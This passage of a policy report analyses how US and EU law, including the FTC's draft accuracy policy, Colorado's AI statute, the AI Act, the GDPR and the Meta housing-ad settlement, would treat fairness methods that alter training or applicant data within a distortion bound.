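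The FTC published its draft in July 2026 as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers outputs towards another objective may be deceiving them. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to correct perceived "historical injustices" in the facts. Complying with a state law would not be a defence. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but a disclosure buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

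If the FTC applied this to altered training data, whether customers knew about the alteration would matter more than the size of c. A vendor that sold a credit model as the most accurate available, without mentioning that it had relabelled a fifth of the refusals, would risk a charge of deception. One that prominently disclosed the alteration, its purpose and its bounds would have a good defence, although the disclosure might help someone sue over disparate treatment. The draft is non-binding guidance, and Arnold & Porter expect the industry to argue that it doesn't clearly define terms such as "accuracy".

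State Attorneys General (2026) replied that AI models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejected the assumption that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That assumption is too broad, since correcting a wrongly recorded refusal can improve a model. But accuracy against the original outcomes fell in the 2017 experiments, so a vendor of this method can't assume that fairness and accuracy go together.

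The company xAI sued over the Colorado law, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May, the governor signed a narrower statute to replace the law. The new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October.

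The new law concentrates on notices, records and rights, and several provisions in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would affect a lender or employer that alters data:

- After an adverse outcome, people can ask to correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision. An applicant whose income the rule had lowered could have the real figure restored. The right excludes "opinions, predictions, scores", so a lender might argue that an altered income is merely a step in calculating a score, but an income band looks much more like a fact.
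- They can also ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, which should mean the original record.
- Organisations must keep the records needed to show compliance for three years. These may include "documentation of material mitigation changes", and a change in c made to reduce a group gap would fit that description.
- A vendor must notify its customers of material updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect outputs. A new default for c could easily qualify.

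None of these provisions sets a distortion bound. An organisation may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. An applicant might therefore learn that the lender had withheld something without learning that it was the distortion bound.

The state's attorney general enforces the law, and individuals can't sue under it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding. It also gives businesses little idea whether a badly documented distortion bound would attract the attorney general's attention.

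Some states are still pursuing disparate-impact claims. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting model had disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their college. A national lender therefore can't treat the federal change as permission to ignore differences in outcomes between groups.

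### Where the bound is zero, and who is liable

| Rule | Altering a new applicant's features | Altering only training data | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 test-score ban | Zero for any race- or sex-based change to a test result | No stated limit if the model ignores group; doubtful otherwise | Employer or employment agency |
| ECOA ban on discrimination | Zero for changes based on a protected attribute | Unsettled | Lender |
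| Reasons for credit refusals | Zero for anything that can affect the reasons | No limit | Lender |
| Accuracy of credit reports | Close to zero | No limit | Credit bureau |
| Disparate-impact law, where it applies | No upper limit | No upper limit | Employer or lender |
| FTC's draft policy | No number; disclosure | No number; disclosure | Company that markets or adapts the system |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Effectively zero once a person corrects the data | No number; records and notices | Organisation using the system, and vendor for its own duties |

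The organisation that makes the decision carries most of the liability, even if a vendor chose the distortion bound c. A lender has to give the true reason for a refusal, and a false reason would not be excused because the vendor's software changed the applicant's income. To check its refusal notices, the lender therefore needs the vendor's cost table, bounds and random seeds, and the original and altered versions of every applicant's record.

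Vendors are less protected from discrimination claims than they used to be. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, which makes software that many employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge allowed the age-discrimination claims to continue as a nationwide collective action. If that theory holds, a vendor whose software has a default distortion bound that depends on race could be liable alongside every employer that kept it.

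Contracts can't always shift legal risk to another party. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions. A vendor that chose the bound and a lender that approved it would each be responsible for their own part, and a court would need a record of what each did. The engineer who entered the bound is unlikely to be a defendant, since federal appeals courts have generally held that Title VII claims can be brought against the employer but not against individual employees.

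## European Union law: data accuracy, documentation and justification

Suppose a bank in the European Union uses optimised pre-processing in its original form. It builds the rule with IBM's toolkit, sets the distortion bound c at 0.1, trains its scoring model on altered records and uses the rule to alter new applicants' features too. The AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the equality directives all apply to it. None of them prescribes a value for c, but a bank that can't explain its choice could face legal problems under each.

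### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a broad pause.

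A private bank that puts its system into service before that date is exempt from the duties unless it later significantly changes the system's design. A recital of the original Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider hadn't planned for and that affects compliance. A new value of c could qualify, since the choice of bound could determine whether forty people get loans in the lending example. The bank would argue that it had changed only a setting. Either way, the exemption gives the bank a reason not to correct a bad bound.

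### Altered records and the duty to avoid errors

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures to mitigate them. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's purpose. Optimised pre-processing mitigates bias by altering the data, which appears to breach this second requirement.

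Whether altering the outcome label Y breaches EU data accuracy rules depends partly on whether Y records repayments or the bank's own past decisions. Changing a default into a repayment adds an error to the repayment data, but if Y records the bank's decisions, correcting a discriminatory refusal removes an error. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure.

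But a random rule doesn't know which refusals to correct. Suppose 8 of the 60 refusals in group B were discriminatory, and the rule relabels 8 of the 60 at random. On average it corrects one discriminatory refusal and turns seven justified refusals into approvals. Group B's approval rate is now exactly what it should have been, while the number of wrong records has risen from 8 to about 14. In general, if a share q of the refusals is wrong and the rule relabels the same share at random,

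share of wrong records afterwards = 2q(1 − q)

which is an improvement only if more than half of the refusals were wrong to begin with.

The bank could point out that Article 10 also requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned, and that the altered data are better in that respect. No court has had to reconcile the two requirements, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The most defensible reading is probably that a bank may add only the errors needed to mitigate bias, and only if a method that adds none would work less well. The bank would then first compare its method with reweighing, which leaves every record intact. This reading favours the smallest feasible value of c, or zero if reweighing works as well.

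Article 10 also covers test data. The bank should leave this data unaltered, or the evaluation will measure the model against the bank's own edits.

### Using ethnic origin to correct bias

The GDPR generally prohibits the processing of certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a bank doesn't need an exception to this prohibition to use data on sex to narrow a gap between men and women, though it would need one to use data on ethnic origin to narrow a gap between ethnic groups.

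The 2026 regulation provides an exception in a new Article 4a, which replaces a narrower one in Article 10. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must record why it needed the sensitive data, restrict access to them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Organisations that only use high-risk systems, and those with other AI systems, may also rely on the exception but have no duty to. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. Article 4a is already in force, so the bank can start such processing before December 2027.

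Altering the training data fits these conditions reasonably well, but altering new applicants' features fits them badly because the bank would have to ask every applicant for their ethnic origin for as long as it used the model. It could delete each answer after the random draw, but the correction as a whole would never be finished.

The duty to delete also makes the bank harder to audit. The bank can keep the rule's table of probabilities, which describes types of records rather than individual people. But without each person's group, nobody can rerun the draws or recalculate the gap. A careful bank would have someone check the draws and the gap before it deletes the data, and would keep the group totals. The ban on access by other parties may rule out an outside auditor, depending on how regulators interpret it.

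### Writing down the reason for c

The provider must prepare technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Several items could cover the bound.

| Required content | What the bank would have to write |
|---|---|
| Development methods, including third-party tools and any modifications | That it used IBM's toolkit, and whether it changed the code |
| Key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions | Why the cost table penalises some changes of income more than others |
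| What the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters | What Δ, ε and c do |
| Decisions about trade-offs made to comply with the Act | Why it chose 0.1 and not 0.05 or 0.2 |
| Test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible | How the model performed for each group |
| Relevant changes during the system's life | Any later change to c |

A bank might argue that "parameters" means those of the scoring model, and that c belongs to data preparation. The item on trade-offs would still cover c, because mitigating bias is one of the Act's requirements and the bank gave up some accuracy to do it.

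This is much more than IBM's toolkit records, but while the list requires a reason, it sets no standard for judging whether that reason is good enough. A provider could give Calmon and colleagues' "reasonable to our judgment" as its reason. The documents are also written for supervisors, not applicants. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before use. However, the 2026 changes let public bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor.

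In this case the bank is the provider and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties. If it bought the system, the vendor would be the provider and would have to document c. Companies that supply components must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but the Act exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. A bank that copied demonstration values from IBM's toolkit therefore can't use this provision to make the toolkit's developers explain them.

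### Accuracy depends on purpose

Under the GDPR, organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The reference to purposes gives the bank a good defence for training its model on altered copies of old records, as long as the copies stay out of customers' files. The bank is using the copies to find patterns across thousands of people, and an altered copy doesn't affect the person it describes.

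The bank scores a new applicant in order to judge that person, but the rule may replace a correct income with one that the bank knows is wrong. Calling the altered figure a step in a calculation, much like rounding, would be a weak defence, because the applicant's real income determines a rounded figure but not a randomly drawn one.

Applicants also have a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and a bank would find it hard to justify correcting someone's income and then letting the rule make it inaccurate again. The accuracy principle therefore makes any c above zero difficult to defend for new applicants' features.

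Under the accountability principle, the bank bears the burden of proving that it complies. Before it starts this kind of scoring, it will normally need a data protection impact assessment, which has to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so the bank could defend its choice of c there. The bank must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", so a panel like the ones Shah recruited could have a formal role. The AI Act will require a separate assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but since the 2026 changes the bank can refer to the data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

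### What the bank must tell an applicant

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

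In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened the range of organisations that have to answer for a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. Lenders make the final decision, but the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So if the bank nearly always followed scores bought from a vendor that altered applicants' features, the vendor would itself owe applicants an explanation. Because the ruling concerned a probability value, it might not cover a credit bureau that only transformed the features and left the scoring to the bank, as McNamara and colleagues propose.

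A second case shows what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate.

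The applicant in the earlier example needed 100 points and had 105, but the rule lowered their recorded income and left them with 90. An explanation of the procedure actually applied would have to mention the rule, and an explanation of what different data would have changed the result would have to point to the applicant's own, correct data. If the rule lowers the income of 5% of such applicants, the bank's most useful advice would be to apply again, since the next draw would probably leave their income unchanged. If the probabilities depend on sex or ethnic origin, the bank has to disclose that as well, because it used those data. American lenders have a similar problem with their refusal notices.

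A bank that alters only its training data can give a much simpler explanation, based on the applicant's real income. It is less clear whether the "principles actually applied" include editing other people's records. The ruling focuses on how the company used the applicant's own data, so the applicant probably has no right to be told the value of c.

The bank also cannot withhold c simply by calling it a trade secret. The Court rejected national rules that generally exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The bank would have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would then weigh the applicant's interest against the bank's, a procedure Loomis did not have in Wisconsin.

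### Direct discrimination and positive action

EU equality law prohibits discrimination in access to credit based on race, ethnic origin or sex. The EU's directives on age, religion and disability apply mainly to employment, so a bank that repaired its loan data by age would have to check national law.

A bank can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. For direct discrimination based on ethnic origin, the directive allows almost no exceptions. If the rule gives two applicants with the same income different chances of having their data altered because of their ethnic origin, this looks like direct discrimination. Arguments about the size of c would then help the bank only if the alteration counted as positive action.

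The directives let member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages, but a private bank probably could not rely on this without national legislation. The Court has also limited such measures in employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room for a male candidate's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that could put a less qualified candidate ahead of a better qualified one. Raising some women's recorded incomes at random is automatic, ignores individual circumstances and can put a weaker application ahead of a stronger one. The bank's position might be slightly better because lending isn't always a competition for a fixed number of places.

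This leaves training data, used with a model that ignores the group, as the realistic place for an argument about proportionality.

### Is a small bound the neutral choice?

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides fairness metrics by how they treat existing bias. A bias-preserving metric uses past outcomes as the benchmark, for instance by comparing error rates measured against them, so a model that perfectly reproduced discriminatory decisions would satisfy it. A bias-transforming metric, such as equal approval rates, does not use past outcomes as the benchmark. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims for substantive equality, and that an organisation using bias-preserving metrics to make decisions about people may have to justify the resulting disadvantage.

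Optimised pre-processing combines bias-transforming and bias-preserving measures. The tolerance ε is bias-transforming because it limits differences in approval rates. But c and Δ measure every change from the existing records, which makes those records the benchmark. If Wachter and colleagues are right, a bank can't present a small c as the cautious default, because it has to justify the bias it leaves in place as well as the changes it makes.

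Their opening example also shows why people might want a bound. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled exams with an algorithm that fitted students' grades to their school's past results. Strong students at historically weak schools got lower grades than they deserved. Although Ofqual was preserving an old pattern and the bank would be changing one, a student marked down to fit the totals has much the same complaint as an applicant whose recorded income the rule has lowered.

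### Proportionality as a test for c

A refused applicant from group B can ask why the bank didn't alter more records, since part of the gap remains, while someone who lost a loan because of the alterations can ask why it altered so many. American disparate-impact law mostly supports the first question. In the EU, the bank can use proportionality to answer both, under equality law and in its data protection assessment.

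Suppose the bank tests five bounds and gets these invented results:

| c | Gap in the model's approval rates | Records altered per 1,000 | Defaults among approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 14 points | 20 | 4.0% |
| 0.10 | 9 points | 40 | 4.1% |
| 0.15 | 8 points | 60 | 4.6% |
| 0.20 | 8 points | 80 | 5.1% |

The bank can rule out 0.20, because 0.15 achieves the same gap with fewer alterations and fewer defaults. It would also struggle to defend 0 or 0.05, since 0.10 narrows the gap considerably with almost no increase in defaults. Compared with 0.10, a bound of 0.15 narrows the gap by one more point, but it alters 20 more records and raises defaults by half a percentage point. Proportionality doesn't determine how to weigh these effects against each other. The bank's choice of 0.10 looks reasonable here, but only because the bank has the table to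 compare it with the alternatives.

There may also be no bound that passes the test. In the earlier lending example, altering the data at the smallest feasible bound didn't achieve its aim, and altering them at a looser bound wasn't necessary, because a model that ignored the group did just as well on unaltered data.

The evidence therefore has to cover decisions as well as the altered dataset. The bank should repeat each test with several random seeds, report the uncertainty, and compare the results with those from reweighing and from correcting the model's scores. It needs real repayment records for these tests, and it has to justify its cost table and its target as well as c. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so even ε lacks the benchmark that American employers have had.

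### Technical standards

Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. In a guide written before the 2026 amendments, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed a European standard on managing bias as still under development.

ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression models, and IEEE 7003 sets out processes for dealing with bias while developing an algorithm. Neither is a harmonised European standard, so following them wouldn't give the bank a presumption of conformity, though it could cite them as evidence of good practice.

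Prescribing one value of c for every cost table wouldn't make sense, so a general standard could instead require providers to publish the cost table with the bound, report the smallest feasible value and the results for values above and below the chosen one, and name the person who chose it.

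## The Meta housing-advertising settlement: numerical tolerances under outside review

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US government lawsuit by promising to keep group differences in the delivery of housing ads within agreed numerical limits. Meta did this by adjusting which ads win its automated auctions, not by optimised pre-processing, so the case involves no altered records and no distortion bound. But it shows how a regulator, a court and an outside reviewer can hold a company to numerical limits on a fairness parameter.

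The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this was the first federal case about algorithmic bias under the Act. The department alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected characteristics, that its "lookalike" tool partly used those characteristics to find similar audiences, and that its delivery algorithms partly used them to decide who in an audience saw an ad.

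Meta denied wrongdoing, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding of liability. Meta agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce differences by sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's case page.

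### How Meta adjusts delivery

Meta calls its system the Variance Reduction System. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it changes one term in the auction score:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 2, for a total of 12, and the best rival ad has a total of 15. The housing ad loses. Multiplying its bid by 1.5 raises its total to 17, and it wins.

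After each batch of impressions (single displays of an ad), the system counts how many went to each group. A controller then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer, using these totals and a numerical summary of the viewer's past activity. The controller learned in simulations which adjustments tend to narrow the gap.

Unlike optimised pre-processing, the controller never receives an individual's sex or race, so a man and a woman with identical summaries get the same adjustment. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if Meta's system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic attributes directly.

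Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, given their surname and zip code. Meta counts someone with a 55% probability of being Hispanic as Hispanic. If a person's highest probability is 45%, Meta counts them as unknown and leaves them out of the race figures. It adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy.

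### The limits and one campaign

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Heavy users count for more, so someone who saw 900 ads has three times the weight of someone who saw 300. The agreement's "variance" is not the statistical measure of that name. It is the share of an ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group to match the eligible audience:

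variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of the ad's impressions − group's share of the eligible audience |

Suppose a landlord's ad gets 2,000 impressions:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of the ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 15% | −3 points |
| African American | 14% | 7% | −7 points |
| Other | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

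The differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance for race is half that, 12%. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men receive 58% of the impressions, the variance for sex is 8%. The agreement uses limits of 10% and 5%. This ad meets the 10% limit for sex but neither limit for race. Meta would have to redirect 40 impressions to meet the 10% limit for race, or 140 to meet the 5% limit.

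One such ad does not breach the agreement, because the targets apply to the share of housing ads within each limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave the court these figures in a letter on behalf of both parties:

| Ads covered | Variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
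| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

The December figures apply for the rest of the agreement. If 1,000 ads like the landlord's finish in a later reporting period, at least 810 must have a variance for race of 10% or less. The other 190 may exceed 10% by any amount.

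These limits serve much the same purpose as the discrimination tolerance, ε, but they are looser than they look. With an evenly split audience, a variance of 10% allows one sex to receive 60% of the impressions and the other 40%. That is a ratio of 1.5, or ε = 0.5, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A variance of 5% allows 55% and 45%, or ε of about 0.22, which would pass. The limits protect small groups even less. If African American users make up 10% of the eligible audience, Meta could show the ad to none of them and still meet the 10% limit, whereas a limit on the ratio between groups would not allow that.

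### How the parties reached the numbers

The original settlement left the targets to be negotiated later. Meta had to report on its tests at monthly meetings while it worked on proposed figures. If the parties had not agreed by the end of 2022, the settlement would have become void and both sides would have returned to their earlier legal positions. The court allowed a short extension, and the parties announced the final figures on 9 January 2023.

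The letter gives no reason for any of the percentages. Figures such as 72.2% look more like forecasts from test results than judgements about how much difference is acceptable. The first results fit that guess, since Meta already met six of the eight targets that would apply four months later.

The choice of baseline was also a judgement. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) says that the company and the government agreed to use the eligible audience, although this ignores differences in how interested people are in an ad. Neither users nor advertisers were parties to the agreement.

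### The reviewer, the results and the court

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Meta pays for the review. The agreement excluded any firm that Meta or the Justice Department had already used in the case and required candidates to disclose other work for either side in the previous five years.

Meta reports every four months. For the period ending on 30 April 2023, it reported on 30 May, and Guidehouse published its review on 29 June. These are the first results and those for May to August 2024, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

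| Variance limit | Target, first period | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met every target for ads with at least 300 impressions in both periods. Its own two-week live test is better evidence of how much the system contributed. Compared with a control group, the version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race.

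If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and its remedy. After two consecutive failures, the parties could start a formal dispute process. If negotiation failed, either side could ask the court for "any remedy authorized by law or equity". The agreement set no automatic fine for missing a target.

The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the court kept jurisdiction only for its term. Unless the parties extended it, the court could no longer enforce the targets after that date, and the government was no longer bound by its promise not to sue again over the same allegations. It is unclear how the agreement ended or whether anything replaced it.

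### The settings beneath the targets

Guidehouse recalculated the shares from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same results. Because it had no data on individual users, it tested the earlier steps of the calculation on artificial data. Those tests showed how much the results depend on settings that aren't part of the headline targets.

One measurement setting is the probability threshold at which BISG assigns someone to a race. Meta used 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable because it is common practice. When Guidehouse raised it to 60% on the artificial data, without privacy noise in either case, the share of ads within the 10% limit fell from 96.0% to 59.5%, and the share within the 5% limit fell from 54.2% to 12.9%. These results show that a variance target means little without the measurement settings, just as c means little without the cost table, but they don't predict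 what would happen to Meta's real ads.

Privacy noise also affects the measured variance, which ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% for one artificial ad over 30 runs on unchanged data. But on average the noise raised the measured variance, so it is unlikely to have helped Meta meet the targets in the first period.

### What independent researchers measured

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, spending $20 on each ad. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that ad. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% for every unlabelled ad and below 10% for every labelled one.

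The researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated this baseline from the average delivery of the labelled ads. Comparing the labelled ads with their own average makes them look close to the baseline almost automatically. However, the groups' shares of the accounts Meta had matched to the researchers' lists were nearly the same as the estimate, so the result is probably sound.

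Alongside the improvement, the system reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The agreement permits this because it limits only differences between groups. Splitting the budget equally among four groups by race and sex generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the drawbacks came from Meta's method rather than the aim of balanced delivery.

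Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets:

- The targets count impressions, not people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience is half men and half women.
- Each ad counts equally, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Meta could in theory leave ads like these unadjusted and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers don't show that it did.
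- Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but had little means of checking the impression counts themselves, and it received no information about costs.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, for which the agreement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% for the unlabelled ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

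### No limit on changes for an individual

Neither the settlement nor the letter limits how far Meta may change delivery for any one person, so the agreement has no equivalent of c. Meta's engineers chose fixed multipliers, which the agreement doesn't mention. The upward multiplier would have lifted a housing ad to the top of roughly 40% of past auctions, and the downward one would have dropped it to the bottom of roughly 85%. The multipliers limit the adjustment in a single auction, but not how many of a person's auctions the system may change.

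An equivalent of the distortion bound would cap, for each kind of user, the probability that the system changes which ad they see. With a cap of 0.1, someone who sees 300 ads a month would have at most 30 of them changed on average. Omitting such a cap does less harm here than it would in lending, because a different ad doesn't put a false income or conviction into anyone's record. The settlement also requires Meta to keep active housing ads in a public library, where people can find ads the system didn't show them.

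### What another regulator could copy

A regulator could use the same kind of agreement to set c for a lender. The agreement would have to specify the cost table, the bound for each kind of record, ε, and the dates of any changes, and require regular public reports. Meta's staged deadlines and its duty to explain failures would transfer easily.

The reviewer would need more information than Guidehouse received. Group totals are enough to check ε, but checking c requires the table of alteration probabilities or the original and altered versions of each record. The limits would also have to apply to every model, because a lender may have only one scoring model. Meta runs so many housing ads that the parties could instead set targets for the share that comply.

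Other parts of the arrangement depended on the lawsuit, because the prospect of litigation gave Meta a reason to accept the targets. Federal agencies have since turned against disparate-impact claims. Meta could also afford a reviewer and a team of several dozen specialists. A small lender could publish its bound and hire an auditor, but without a court order or a regulator's rule it could loosen the bound whenever compliance became expensive.
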